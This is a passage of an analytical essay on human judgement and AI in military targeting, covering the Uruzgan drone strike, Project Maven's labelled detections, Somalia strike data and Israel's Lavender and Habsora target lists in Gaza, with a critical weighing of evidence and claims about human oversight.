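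When the drone crew could not see any weapons, the pilot explained that Afghan fighters hid them under their clothes, so almost nothing the crew saw could count as evidence that the group was unarmed. The crew also used "positive identification" to mean having spotted a rifle, which is a much lower standard than reasonable certainty that a group of people are fighters. They discussed the children as adolescents, so the children's presence no longer stood in the way of a strike. Under the loose definition of "imminent", even distant vehicles driving away could remain an imminent threat for as long as someone could imagine them turning back.

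Holder argues that a preoccupation with meeting the criteria gave people a reason to interpret what they saw as meeting them, but not to ask who was in the vehicles. He does not accuse anyone of knowing that the passengers were civilians.

McHale's team continued this work in the inquiry, beginning almost every interview by asking the witness to interpret the rules of engagement. McHale criticised the misuse of "positive identification" and the pilot's changes to the screeners' reports. But he paid no serious attention to the air controller's part in redescribing children as possible fighters, and called him "the most mature voice on the radio". He concluded that the strike was within the rules, though contrary to the intent of McChrystal's directive on protecting civilians. Holder (2026) expands this analysis in *Aerial Targeting and the Laws of War*, a book about how the strike came to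 count as lawful, both when the helicopters fired and after two investigations.

A soldier who suspects that a vehicle is hostile ought to look for evidence before he fires, so a law-abiding soldier might well say "we need enough to engage". The rules also delayed the attack by almost four hours. It is more worrying that, as Holder shows, the drone crew and the air controller did not look for evidence that the suspicion was wrong.

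Cowan, a lawyer, did however apply the same rules to the same video, and he concluded that an airstrike was unjustified. His advice is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that trained people can make the rules permit whatever they like. The rules could have stopped this attack if his advice had reached the man giving the order. But Cowan's later testimony fits Holder's account much better than his advice does. When McHale's legal adviser questioned him, Cowan said that the vehicles had met "the definition of imminent threat" at all times.

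Holder wrote the 2021 report for Article 36, an organisation that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons. He uses the Uruzgan strike to reject the argument that obeying existing law protects civilians well enough. One strike is enough to show that conduct the military judged lawful may still kill civilians needlessly. Holder acknowledges that he cannot tell from it how often people build a case for an attack in this way, but he has some indirect evidence that the practice was ordinary, because the investigators passed over so much of it without comment.

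### In the room with one crew

Holder had warned about this evidence a year earlier, in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* (2020). The transcript records everything the drone crew said to each other, but records the air controller and the helicopter crews only when they were on the same radio channel. It therefore puts the reader "in the room" with a few people in Nevada who curse and joke, while dozens of others, some with far more power over the outcome, are absent.

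His example is what the sensor operator said to the mission coordinator just before the strike: "Remember, Killchain!" The journalist Andrew Cockburn described this in a book as a reminder to concentrate on the task at hand, which readers could easily take to mean killing the target quickly. But the mission coordinator did no targeting, and the helicopters were going to fire first. The crew's safety observer explained to the inquiry that people typed "kill chain" in the chat room to stop others from posting unimportant messages. The sensor operator was teasing a junior colleague about remembering to type it.

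The warning also applies to Holder's own later report, where he writes that those involved never considered that the passengers might not be fighters. This seems true of the people on the transcript, but Gregory relied more on the interviews and so found that the screeners and the lawyer had doubts.

M. C. Elish, the anthropologist who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when a complex system fails, studied drone operations more widely. She spent 14 months between 2010 and 2015 at six places in the United States among Air Force officers, contractors and others who worked on these operations. She writes of "drone operations" rather than drones to draw attention to the work that keeps an aircraft useful. By one estimate that Holder cites, flying a single Predator or Reaper for 24 hours takes 61 people deployed abroad and 149 in the United States.

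Elish could not watch crews train, so she drew on a doctoral thesis about Reaper crews by Tim Cullen, an Air Force major. The crews talked of "building a picture" of what was going on, which they could not do from the video alone. They needed information from troops, commanders and analysts, and had to negotiate with them over what it meant. An officer who spoke to McHale's inquiry similarly described a ground commander as having everything "painted for you". Elish concludes that people work together to make the shared picture on which commanders rely, partly through their trained professional vision.

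She also notes that McHale condemned the crew for a lack of professionalism rather than for cruelty or racism, and that he treated the errors as departures from sound procedures, which left the procedures themselves largely intact. Her reading is persuasive about his criticism of the crew, but he also recommended changes to the organisation's terminology, training and command posts.

### An eager crew or a bad arrangement?

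The drone crew talked openly about their eagerness to strike. The pilot hoped that they would "get to shoot the truck with all the dudes in it", and when the vehicles were fording a river, he said he hoped the passengers would drown. McHale called the crew "almost juvenile in their desire to engage the targets". Their wishes also seem to have affected what they passed on, since they queried every report of a child and welcomed every report of a rifle. The crews in Cullen's thesis took their work seriously, though Cullen was an Air Force officer who wanted readers to respect them. If such crews were typical, the arrangement alone did not make people behave like this. The inquiry heard that the atmosphere in the crew's unit was "like Top Gun". If so, their eagerness came partly from how the unit trained and led its people.

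But eagerness cannot explain why the air controller thought the vehicles were hostile before this crew had seen them. It also cannot explain the reports of rifles, because the screeners in Florida identified weapons that did not exist too. They had no missile to fire, and they had annoyed the crew by reporting children. The chief screener found the dawn prayer suspicious because she had been taught in training that fighters prayed before an attack. The drone crew did not decide to attack and never fired, and the attack seems to have surprised them.

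A more cautious crew would probably have told the air controller that the screeners thought the vehicles were too far away to be flanking. Unlike the reports of children, which he had found a way around, this message would have contradicted his reason for calling the vehicles a threat. He might have dismissed it, since he already knew the vehicles were heading away from him, but it would have been the first expert opinion he had heard against an attack. A different crew could therefore have prevented the strike, though this is far from certain.

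If the screeners or Kandahar had had a direct line to the ground commander, the same eager crew could not have kept the screener's message from him, and he would have learned that a lawyer advised against an airstrike and that his superiors planned to stop and search the vehicles. The captain at Kandahar testified that they would have halted the attack. He had every reason to say so afterwards, but a plan to send other helicopters was already under way, which supports his account. The case against the communication arrangement is therefore stronger than the case against the crew, because the arrangement made the crew's bias so hard for anyone else to correct. The ground commander had hours to decide and full authority to refuse, but his control was poor because so much of his information came through one pilot.

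Showing the video to more people would not have been enough. Colonel Gus Benton, Petit's superior, had it on the wall of his operations centre at Bagram. He came in that morning, asked "Have we dropped?" and telephoned Petit at 8.20 to press for a strike, because he believed the vehicles were closing in on Khod. He told the inquiry that he had "missed" an icon in the corner of the screen, which showed that they were heading south-west, away from the village.

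## Project Maven and the labels behind machine-detected targets

During the Uruzgan operation, people in Florida watched the drone's video and typed what they saw. In April 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven to automate part of this kind of work with software that would detect objects in drone video and point them out to analysts. Supporters expected better recognition to prevent mistaken strikes. Lucy Suchman argues that a program can recognise a truck perfectly even when no one has good grounds to attack it.

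### From drone video to a labelled box

Before Maven, according to Allen (2017) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, analysts counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet or slide. A team working around the clock could examine only a fraction of one drone's footage, and nobody looked at most of the footage collected. Experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting things in video seemed to qualify, although Allen concedes that the same video can help decide whether a person is taking part in hostilities and is therefore a lawful target.

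Maven used machine learning, in which engineers don't write rules for recognising a truck but train a program on examples that people have labelled. People first mark each object of interest in stored images and give it a name from a fixed list. The program then predicts the labels, and a training procedure adjusts it whenever a prediction differs from the human label. Engineers test the result on labelled images kept out of training. In use, the program marks and names objects in new video, and analysts receive these detections.

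Project Maven's first list had 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the war against Islamic State (ISIS), according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. Allen reports that people labelled more than 150,000 images for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. The team needed so many because a truck looks different from another height or angle. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* describes how the team also connected the program to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps tool that worked out an object's coordinates and showed it on a map.

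Reports of the early results differ widely. According to UAS Vision, in the first trials, with a small drone in the Middle East, the program correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time, and about 80 per cent after just over a week of updates. The journalist Katrina Manson gives a less favourable account in her book *Project Maven* (2026). More than half of the early detections were wrong, according to Kraus's (2026) review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The article *Point, click, destroy* mentions clouds that the program labelled as flying school buses. These reports may all be accurate, because a program of this kind does worse the less a place resembles its training images. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the place and the kind of object are also given.

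### What "ISIS" adds to "pickup truck"

The Pentagon disclosed the number of classes but not the list. One label, "ISIS pickup truck", did reach the press. In *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare*, Suchman counts it among the 38 classes, though she left open in an earlier paper whether it was one.

Anyone looking at the image can check the label "pickup truck", but "ISIS" is harder to check unless the truck carries a flag. The person who labelled it may have known that an informant had reported the truck or seen it leave a building that ISIS used, or may simply have assumed that armed men in that district belonged to ISIS. The reason was probably not visible in the picture, and the program had only the picture to learn from. If a similar truck drives past a year later, the program may give it the same label, even though no informant has ever mentioned that truck.

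Engineers call the labelled examples "ground truth". Suchman draws on Florian Jaton, who studies how computer scientists build algorithms. He found that they use the same kind of database to develop a program and to measure its accuracy. The accuracy they report is therefore the program's agreement with the people who labelled the examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the labellers are right about 70 per cent of the trucks they call ISIS trucks. The program agrees with them on 90 per cent of the trucks to which it gives that label, and none of the others belong to ISIS. Then

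P(truck belongs to ISIS, given the program's label) = 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%.

If engineers perfect the program, its test score rises from 90 to 100 per cent, but the share of flagged trucks that really belong to ISIS rises only to 70 per cent. The test would not reveal the remaining errors. To find them, someone would have to check who owned the trucks.

A program need not copy all of its labellers' mistakes, although the example assumes that it does. Random slips tend to average out over thousands of images, so a program can be more reliable than the tired people who labelled its examples. Suchman's view that software cannot improve on the guesses in its data is therefore too strong for careless errors. It does hold for assumptions that all the labellers share, like those that misled people at Kunduz and Uruzgan, because these do not average out.

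An analyst who receives the detection has less chance to question it than the drone crew had at Uruzgan. That crew could ask the screeners what they had seen, and the inquiry could later compare the screeners' messages with what the pilot passed on. The analyst gets only a label and a position on a map. The label looks like sensor data, but it depends on a labeller's opinion about who drives such trucks, formed months earlier while looking at another truck. Any doubts the labeller had do not appear on the analyst's screen.

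### Precision and validity

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, Suchman develops her distinction between precision in hitting a target and validity in choosing one from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missiles. Those missiles were aimed at known military installations, so accuracy meant hitting them from thousands of miles away. She argues that officials applied this sense of accuracy to drone strikes, although hitting a person accurately doesn't establish that the person is a legitimate target.

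She illustrates the gap with the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count of 3,341 people killed by American drones in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. The Bureau identified 52 of them as high-profile targets, 190 as children and another 534 as civilians. It listed the remaining 2,565, about 77 per cent, as "other". Many of these may have been ordinary fighters, so the figures do not show that most of the dead were innocent. But even if every missile had landed exactly where its crew aimed it, we would still not know who those 2,565 people were.

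Suchman's distinction leaves out detection, which is a separate task from hitting an object or judging whether it may lawfully be hit. Better detection sometimes makes the choice of target more valid. *Point, click, destroy* describes an analyst who, just before a drone strike, noticed a shepherd walking into view. Spotting him had taken the analyst 40 seconds. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. A bystander's presence can be seen on camera and bears directly on whether an attack is lawful.

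A camera shows at most some clues to a person's allegiance or intention. American intelligence officials hoped to infer the rest from movement. Suchman quotes a contractor's presentation on "activity-based intelligence", according to which, where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible". At Uruzgan, the actions that seemed to reveal an enemy were driving before dawn, stopping to pray and turning west. Software trained on labels based on such actions would have found more such convoys, and found them faster. Such software also has few good examples to learn from. Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google's parent company and a supporter of Maven, said in 2017 that AI is much harder to apply to terrorism than to traffic because terrorism is so rare.

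Suchman concludes that misidentification has no technological solution. This conclusion is too strong in the shepherd's case, but it is persuasive in the case of the passengers at Uruzgan, whom everyone could see.

### The military's case

Work regarded it as only a hypothesis that AI would reduce mistaken attacks by identifying targets better. The Maven staff whom Manson interviewed were more certain. One had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011 and told her that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Another wrote that the ten civilians killed by a drone strike in Kabul during the 2021 withdrawal would be alive if opposition at Google had not delayed the project. Maven played no part in that strike. Google's employees had protested in 2018 when they learned of the company's work on Maven. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract, which ended in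 March 2019.

Work's argument has some support. Kraus writes that during one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The Pulitzer Center (2023) describes a strike in Somalia in which an American task force mistook a woman and a child for one adult man and never learned how many people it had killed. This case also seems to support Work, because a good detector should be able to tell two people from one.

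The Kabul claim is weaker because it depends on what the analysts got wrong. A detector might have saved people near the target if the analysts overlooked them, but if the analysts saw everyone and misjudged who they were, it would probably have confirmed what they already believed. The Maven veteran also told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", which is hard to reconcile with the Patriot software that classified a Tornado as a missile.

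Software that makes each strike more accurate can still lead to more deaths if it also makes strikes easier to carry out. Finding out whether it has done so requires looking at what happened where the Pentagon used it.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

The Pentagon introduced Maven in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by US special forces. In November 2026 Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Intercept published a joint investigation of what followed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the software had reduced harm there. Airwars compared strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven's introduction with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them.

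| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, or 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect the higher rate. That rate is weak evidence, because one or two strikes that kill many civilians can change it a lot. The share of strikes that harmed civilians isn't much more reliable, because it is based on roughly nine such strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size.

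The rules had also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". This removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes and more deaths without any software. Since the designation came nine months before Maven, the "before" column mixes strikes under the old rules with strikes under the new ones. Comparing those nine months with the period after December would be more informative, because the looser rules applied in both.

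The software may hardly have been used at first. According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". It could not have caused or prevented deaths while it was disconnected. With a contractor's help, the operators later found it useful at times.

The number of dead is disputed. According to Democracy Now!'s *Airwars Reports U.S.-Led Strikes Killed Up to 139 Somali Civilians Since 2007* (2020), US Africa Command had acknowledged two civilian deaths in Somalia by February 2020, while Airwars estimated 71 to 139 since 2007. Airwars' latest minimum for just the four years in the table is 104, so it must have added cases since then or begun to count more broadly.

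The Somali figures therefore don't show that Maven killed anyone. If the software was in use, though, they count against the confident claim that it saves lives, because a large benefit should have been visible in them. The investigators note that a project meant to find more targets and speed up targeting would be expected to lead to more strikes. That is plausible, but looser rules would have had the same effect.

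### The vehicle at Barisha

Shabibi also describes one attack in Syria in October 2019. American special forces were raiding the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha, and most of their surveillance was trained on it. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home after a day at an olive press. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, and helicopters fired on Barakat's vehicle. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and part of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians.

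If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, which the helicopters then hit. The mistake was taking the men inside for a threat, and possibly no machine had any part in that. A commander with troops on the ground at night might well have fired on an unknown vehicle however it had been found. But his observers had missed this one, so without Maven he would quite likely never have had to decide whether to fire.

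This complicates the idea of the human as a check on the machine. A reviewer checking the software's output for errors would have found none, because the detection was correct. The commander needed some other way to learn who was in the vehicle, and enough time to use it. Suchman's distinction is most useful in this case because the better a detector is at finding things, the more often someone has to judge what they are, with no more knowledge of the place than before.

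Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine officer who ran Maven, said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". That remained formally true at Barisha, where a person ordered the attack. Judging whether that person's control was more than nominal would require knowing how long he had to decide, what the detection looked like when it reached him and what else he knew about the vehicle.

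Cukor also hoped that an analyst would be able to do two or three times as much work. That could happen because the software takes over the counting and leaves analysts free to think about what they see, as Allen expected, or because they give each detection a half or a third of the attention. An officer who later used Maven told Manson that he agreed with its conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That sounds like less attention to each detection, though an officer who has found a program reliable on easy images may be right to go through them quickly.

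### What the classified records leave unknown

The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. Maven's budget is classified, and the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for most of its existence. The Intercept's article calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

To do better, researchers would need to know for each strike whether a detection came before it, what label the detection carried, who saw it and what other evidence they had. They could then compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. They would also need records of attacks called off because the software had found a shepherd or a child. Those cases would be the best evidence in Maven's favour, but they are secret too. Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google and built the later Maven Smart System, told the investigators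 that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but nobody can test that claim with the public records.

Secrecy also affects the people who were hit. Maven's part in the raid at Barisha became public only with Manson's book in 2026, so when Barakat disputed the military's account, he had no reason to ask how a computer had labeled his friends' vehicle. The Pentagon also never released the results of a second review, which it had opened after NPR investigated the attack.

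## Target lists and brief human review in Gaza

Nobody has made public how long the commander at Barisha considered the vehicle that Maven had found. *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation of targeting in Gaza by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, quotes an intelligence officer who said they spent about 20 seconds on each person a program had marked as a militant, checking that the person was a man.

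Abraham has described two targeting programs. Lavender marks people, and Habsora ("the Gospel") recommends buildings to bomb. The Israeli army used both in the war that began after Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Most of what outsiders know about how officers used the programs comes from anonymous intelligence personnel, and the army disputes much of it.

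### Habsora and the supply of buildings

The first report, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, appeared in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said that Habsora processes more surveillance data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites to attack, including the homes of suspected militants. Each target file includes the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. If the general order is "Collateral Damage 5", officers may attack any target for which that number is five or fewer.

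Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and in 2021 its new machine produced 100 a day. One soldier from the unit that prepares the targets said its members worked from a checklist, had no time to look into a target in depth, and felt that superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. In four earlier operations it attacked about 100 to 190 a day, and intelligence sources said that even at that rate it ran out of worthwhile targets within ten days in 2021 and three weeks in 2014. Habsora may explain why the air force did not run out in 2023, but the army had also broadened what it counted as a target. In the first five days, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed were "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings.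 Sources said the army hit these mainly to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, though the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

### From a score to a strike

Abraham's six sources for Lavender had all served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said the program was trained on data about known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then compared almost everyone in Gaza with them and scored each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of the intelligence unit 8200 describes a similar machine and gives examples of what might raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, which people fleeing bombs also do.

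Anyone whose score passed a threshold became a potential target, and officers changed the threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the lower threshold brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Some of them may have scored highly because of how Lavender was trained. A source who had worked with its data scientists said that the scientists had included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry in the training data, so the data already treated some civil servants as militants.

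After the check that the target was male, officers entered the name in a tracking program, such as "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when the person seemed to have come home. Other software estimated how many people were in the house by taking the number who had lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had left, a household of ten was counted as five. The method could not account for families who had moved in for shelter, and one source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there.

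If the estimate was within the permitted number, the air force could bomb the house, usually with an unguided bomb if the target was junior. The strike might come hours later. In one case officers knew that a man was home at 8 p.m., but the bomb fell at 3 a.m., after he had moved to another house with his family. Two other families with children were in the bombed building. In previous wars, intelligence staff had listened to relatives' phone calls after such attacks to learn who had died. Abraham's sources said that the army dropped this step for junior targets to save time, which also removed an obvious way of discovering Lavender's mistakes. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, likewise found no sign that anyone corrected the model while it was in use.

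### 37,000 people, 20 seconds and one question

Four of the six sources said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. At 20 seconds each, checking all of them would take

37,000 × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours.

Twenty-six people could do that in one eight-hour shift. If each check took two hours, 100 people working eight hours a day would need about three months. An army that wanted to attack the people on such a list within weeks could hardly examine each of them properly. This calculation only illustrates the scale, because 37,000 was a peak figure, many of those people were never attacked, and no source said that officers reviewed the entire list.

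About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The sample did at least measure the right thing, which is the share of marked people who really belonged to Hamas. If the rate held for the whole list,

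0.10 × 37,000 = 3,700 people

were on it by mistake. With a sample of 300, chance alone could put the true number about 1,300 higher or lower.

There are better reasons to doubt the 10 per cent error rate. The staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which would include police officers on its payroll who did not belong to its military wing. Lowering the threshold would also have added people whom the program rated less likely to be militants. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people listed were militants, the list contained 33,300 of them, but Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters could make up the difference, but Lavender would then have had to find most of the militants in Gaza while making few mistakes. It seems more likely that the list was longest when the definition of a militant was broadest, and that more than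 a tenth of the people on it were then misidentified.

The check that followed could do little about this. Officers listened to the target's voice and treated a woman's voice as a sign of a mistake, reasoning that neither military wing had women in its ranks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten of every 100 people are wrongly marked and two of those ten are women. The check removes the two women and leaves eight wrongly marked men among 98, so the error rate falls only from 10 to about 8 per cent. The check would catch a mistake if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when the phone had gone to his son, his older brother or some other man.

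Checking for a male voice could not screen out those men, because a militant's brother has one too. Spending an hour on that check instead of 20 seconds would have caught no more of them. To find the mistake, an officer had to look at why Lavender had marked the man, which the army did not require. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) calls this kind of human involvement "nominal input". B. said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another officer following the same procedure would have approved the same men.

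### The Israeli military's account

In a reply to the Guardian, which published the same testimony, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided. The IDF blamed Hamas for placing its fighters and equipment among civilians, and Abraham's sources partly agreed on this point.

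The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, who appeared as "Colonel Yoav". He described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold. The army had used it in 2021 to find commanders of Hamas missile squads. He also stressed that people made the decisions. He may have been describing a forerunner of Lavender, but the army says it does not use the method he described. The military had also publicly credited Habsora with producing targets "at a fast pace", and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military does not seem to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

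The dispute is sharper over what reviewers did. The directives may well require an independent examination, but officers may still have listened to a voice for only 20 seconds. Records of who opened which intelligence file, and for how long, could settle the dispute, but only the army has them.

The scores, the 37,000, the 10 per cent, the limits on civilian deaths and the 20 seconds all rest on anonymous testimony, and the 20 seconds comes from B. alone. The Guardian's report draws on interviews that +972 shared with it, so it is not separate evidence (Fortune, 2024). Document Journal's *The Israeli military and tech industry collaborate on user-friendly software tools* (2024) quotes from an encounter with a reservist called Isaac, whose superiors encouraged him to use algorithm-generated target lists. This confirms the use of lists but none of the figures. UN data show that by 11 November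 2023 at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 families in the entire 2014 war. The data support the claim that family homes were bombed, but do not show what part software played in choosing them.

American officers who analysed the Israeli approach told Katrina Manson that Israel had not broken the laws of armed conflict, but they thought it was leaning towards autonomous processes, according to GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026).

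### Four parts of the arrangement

If the testimony is accurate, at least four factors determined whether the house of a man marked as a target was bombed, and the sources give some idea of what each contributed.

| Part | What the sources reported | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Lavender scored people, and other programs located them and estimated who was at home | Before the war the army had not routinely tracked junior militants and did not know who they were |
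| Demand for targets | Superiors shouted "Bring us more targets" | Officers lowered the threshold on slow days |
| Permitted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and over 100 for some commanders | When the limit fell to five, officers found it very hard to attack men who were at home with their families |
| Rule for approval | After about two weeks, only a check that the target was male | Officers had earlier checked whether the machine was confused |

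The limit of five is the most important evidence in the table because a single order from above made many attacks impossible, with the same software and reviewers, until commanders raised the limit again. A better classifier would not have protected the families, since even a correctly identified militant could be bombed along with 15 or 20 civilians.

### Killing without passion

Reviewers kept approving the program's targets even though they knew it made mistakes. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Neil Renic, who studies the regulation of armed conflict, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz had already offered a theory that might explain this. They were writing about autonomous weapons in general. Some defenders of these weapons argue that machines will behave better than soldiers because they feel no rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz answer that much of the worst killing in history was cold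 and systematic. In the Vietnam War, for example, American commanders measured success by counting bodies, which gave troops a reason to treat anyone in peasant clothes as an enemy.

They borrow three ideas from Herbert Kelman, a psychologist who studied massacres. Under authorisation, people defer to an authority and take part "without really making a decision". Routinisation breaks the work into details, so there are fewer moments at which anyone might object. Dehumanisation deprives the victims of their standing as people, and Kelman thought that it damaged the perpetrators as well. Renic and Schwarz add that a computer can serve as the authority, because it seems neutral and hardly anyone who uses it understands its workings. (Experiments on deference to machine advice bear on this too.)

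*Inhuman-in-the-loop* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) applied the theory to Habsora four months before the Lavender testimony appeared, and much of that testimony fits the theory. Officers said they had to treat Lavender's output much like an order. B., who checked dozens of people a day, said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Another source called the junior militants "garbage targets".

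But the same sources also described hysteria and a wish for revenge. B. trusted the machine more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", a reason for preferring it that its defenders would recognise. Yet emotion seems to have shaped the policy, if not the way it was carried out. An unemotional program could not restrain commanders who had raised the number of civilians it was permissible to kill.

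Renic and Schwarz go too far when they write that expanding the number of targets is the point and outcome of such systems. Officers can raise the threshold as well as lower it, and the same program would then produce a short list. Schwarz's suggestion in The Conversation that one of Lavender's key equations was "male equals militant" also needs qualifying. The voice check accepted every man, but it was applied only to people Lavender had already selected from the population.

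Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, pays more attention to the thresholds. He argues that the human in the loop has become an alibi for mass killing, and that where people did intervene in Gaza, they seem to have expanded the category of targets rather than questioned it. This usefully corrects the picture of a human who checks a machine. The people who set the threshold and the casualty limit had plenty of control over Lavender, while the person who approved each name had almost none. Downey's point about human intervention is in some tension with his other claim, that the logic of AI itself pushes human input aside.

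### Did the software merely serve a policy?

The simplest explanation of the heavy bombing is that Israel's leaders wanted it and would have carried it out even without Lavender. The anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend (2024), in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, cited experts who held the military leadership and technology companies responsible. Goodfriend (2025), in *Killing at Scale*, made a similar argument from her own research. She cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about a cabinet meeting on 9 October 2023. The air force had attacked 1,500 targets in two days, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not attacked 5,000. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. "I'm not interested in targets", Netanyahu said, and told him to take down houses. A reservist she interviewed said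 that the army wanted to bomb as much as possible after 7 October, "so they let the machines do it".

The timing supports her. B. said that in the first week officers attacked almost without considering civilian deaths, and the army did not approve the automatic use of Lavender's lists until about a week later. One of Abraham's sources, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he is right, it was ending at about the time when, according to others, the army approved automatic use of the lists. Other sources put the widest use of the lists some weeks later, and Abraham does not resolve the conflict. In both accounts, the practice ended because of the need to save munitions, American pressure and the destruction of most homes, not because anyone had changed the software.

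Suchman, though a critic of AI, comes close to this view. In early 2024 she argued that looser rules on buildings and civilian deaths had created a need for "an unbroken stream of candidate targets", which Habsora then met. She also thought that the case for AI targeting had shifted from precision to the speed of destruction, and quoted a military spokesman who said on 9 October 2023 that the emphasis was "on damage and not on accuracy". But he was describing the bombing in general, and a few weeks later an intelligence official still said that Habsora caused minimal harm to non-combatants.

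The policy explanation leaves out the supply of targets. Halevi's answer to Netanyahu shows that he had the aircraft and, it seems, the political backing, but lacked approved targets. Under the old procedure, officers spent a long time establishing that a senior commander was a lawful target and where he lived. They could do this for a few dozen people, but not for tens of thousands of junior militants whose names they did not know. An order to attack all of them would have had little effect without a quick way to produce names. Later, when bombs had become scarcer than targets, the head of the targeting unit boasted that "we have blasted the bottleneck wide open" and asked for more ammunition, according to the Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Algorithmic Supply Chains*.

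Nobody can say how many deaths Lavender added, because without it the army might have bombed more high-rises or whole districts and killed as many people or more. The software does help explain who died. Men who had borrowed a militant's phone died because Lavender linked phones to people and the remaining check was not enough to distinguish one man from another, not because a commander chose to kill them.

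Commanders did not make every important choice, either. One officer told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because attacks were slowing down. It made sense to him at the time, but in retrospect it seemed a serious decision. A permissive policy allowed him to do it, and the software made it as easy as copying a list.

Goodfriend's *Israel, AI, and the Military* (2026) gives AI itself a larger role, arguing from her study of Israeli intelligence units that it is corroding the ethics of military life. Her earlier essay suggests one way this could have happened. Over the decade before the war, the army recruited fewer soldiers who knew enough Arabic to listen to conversations and write intelligence briefings, and put more into technical work on its targeting systems. If commanders had ordered a full review of every name in October 2023,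 fewer people would have been able to carry it out.

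## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the organisation of target approval

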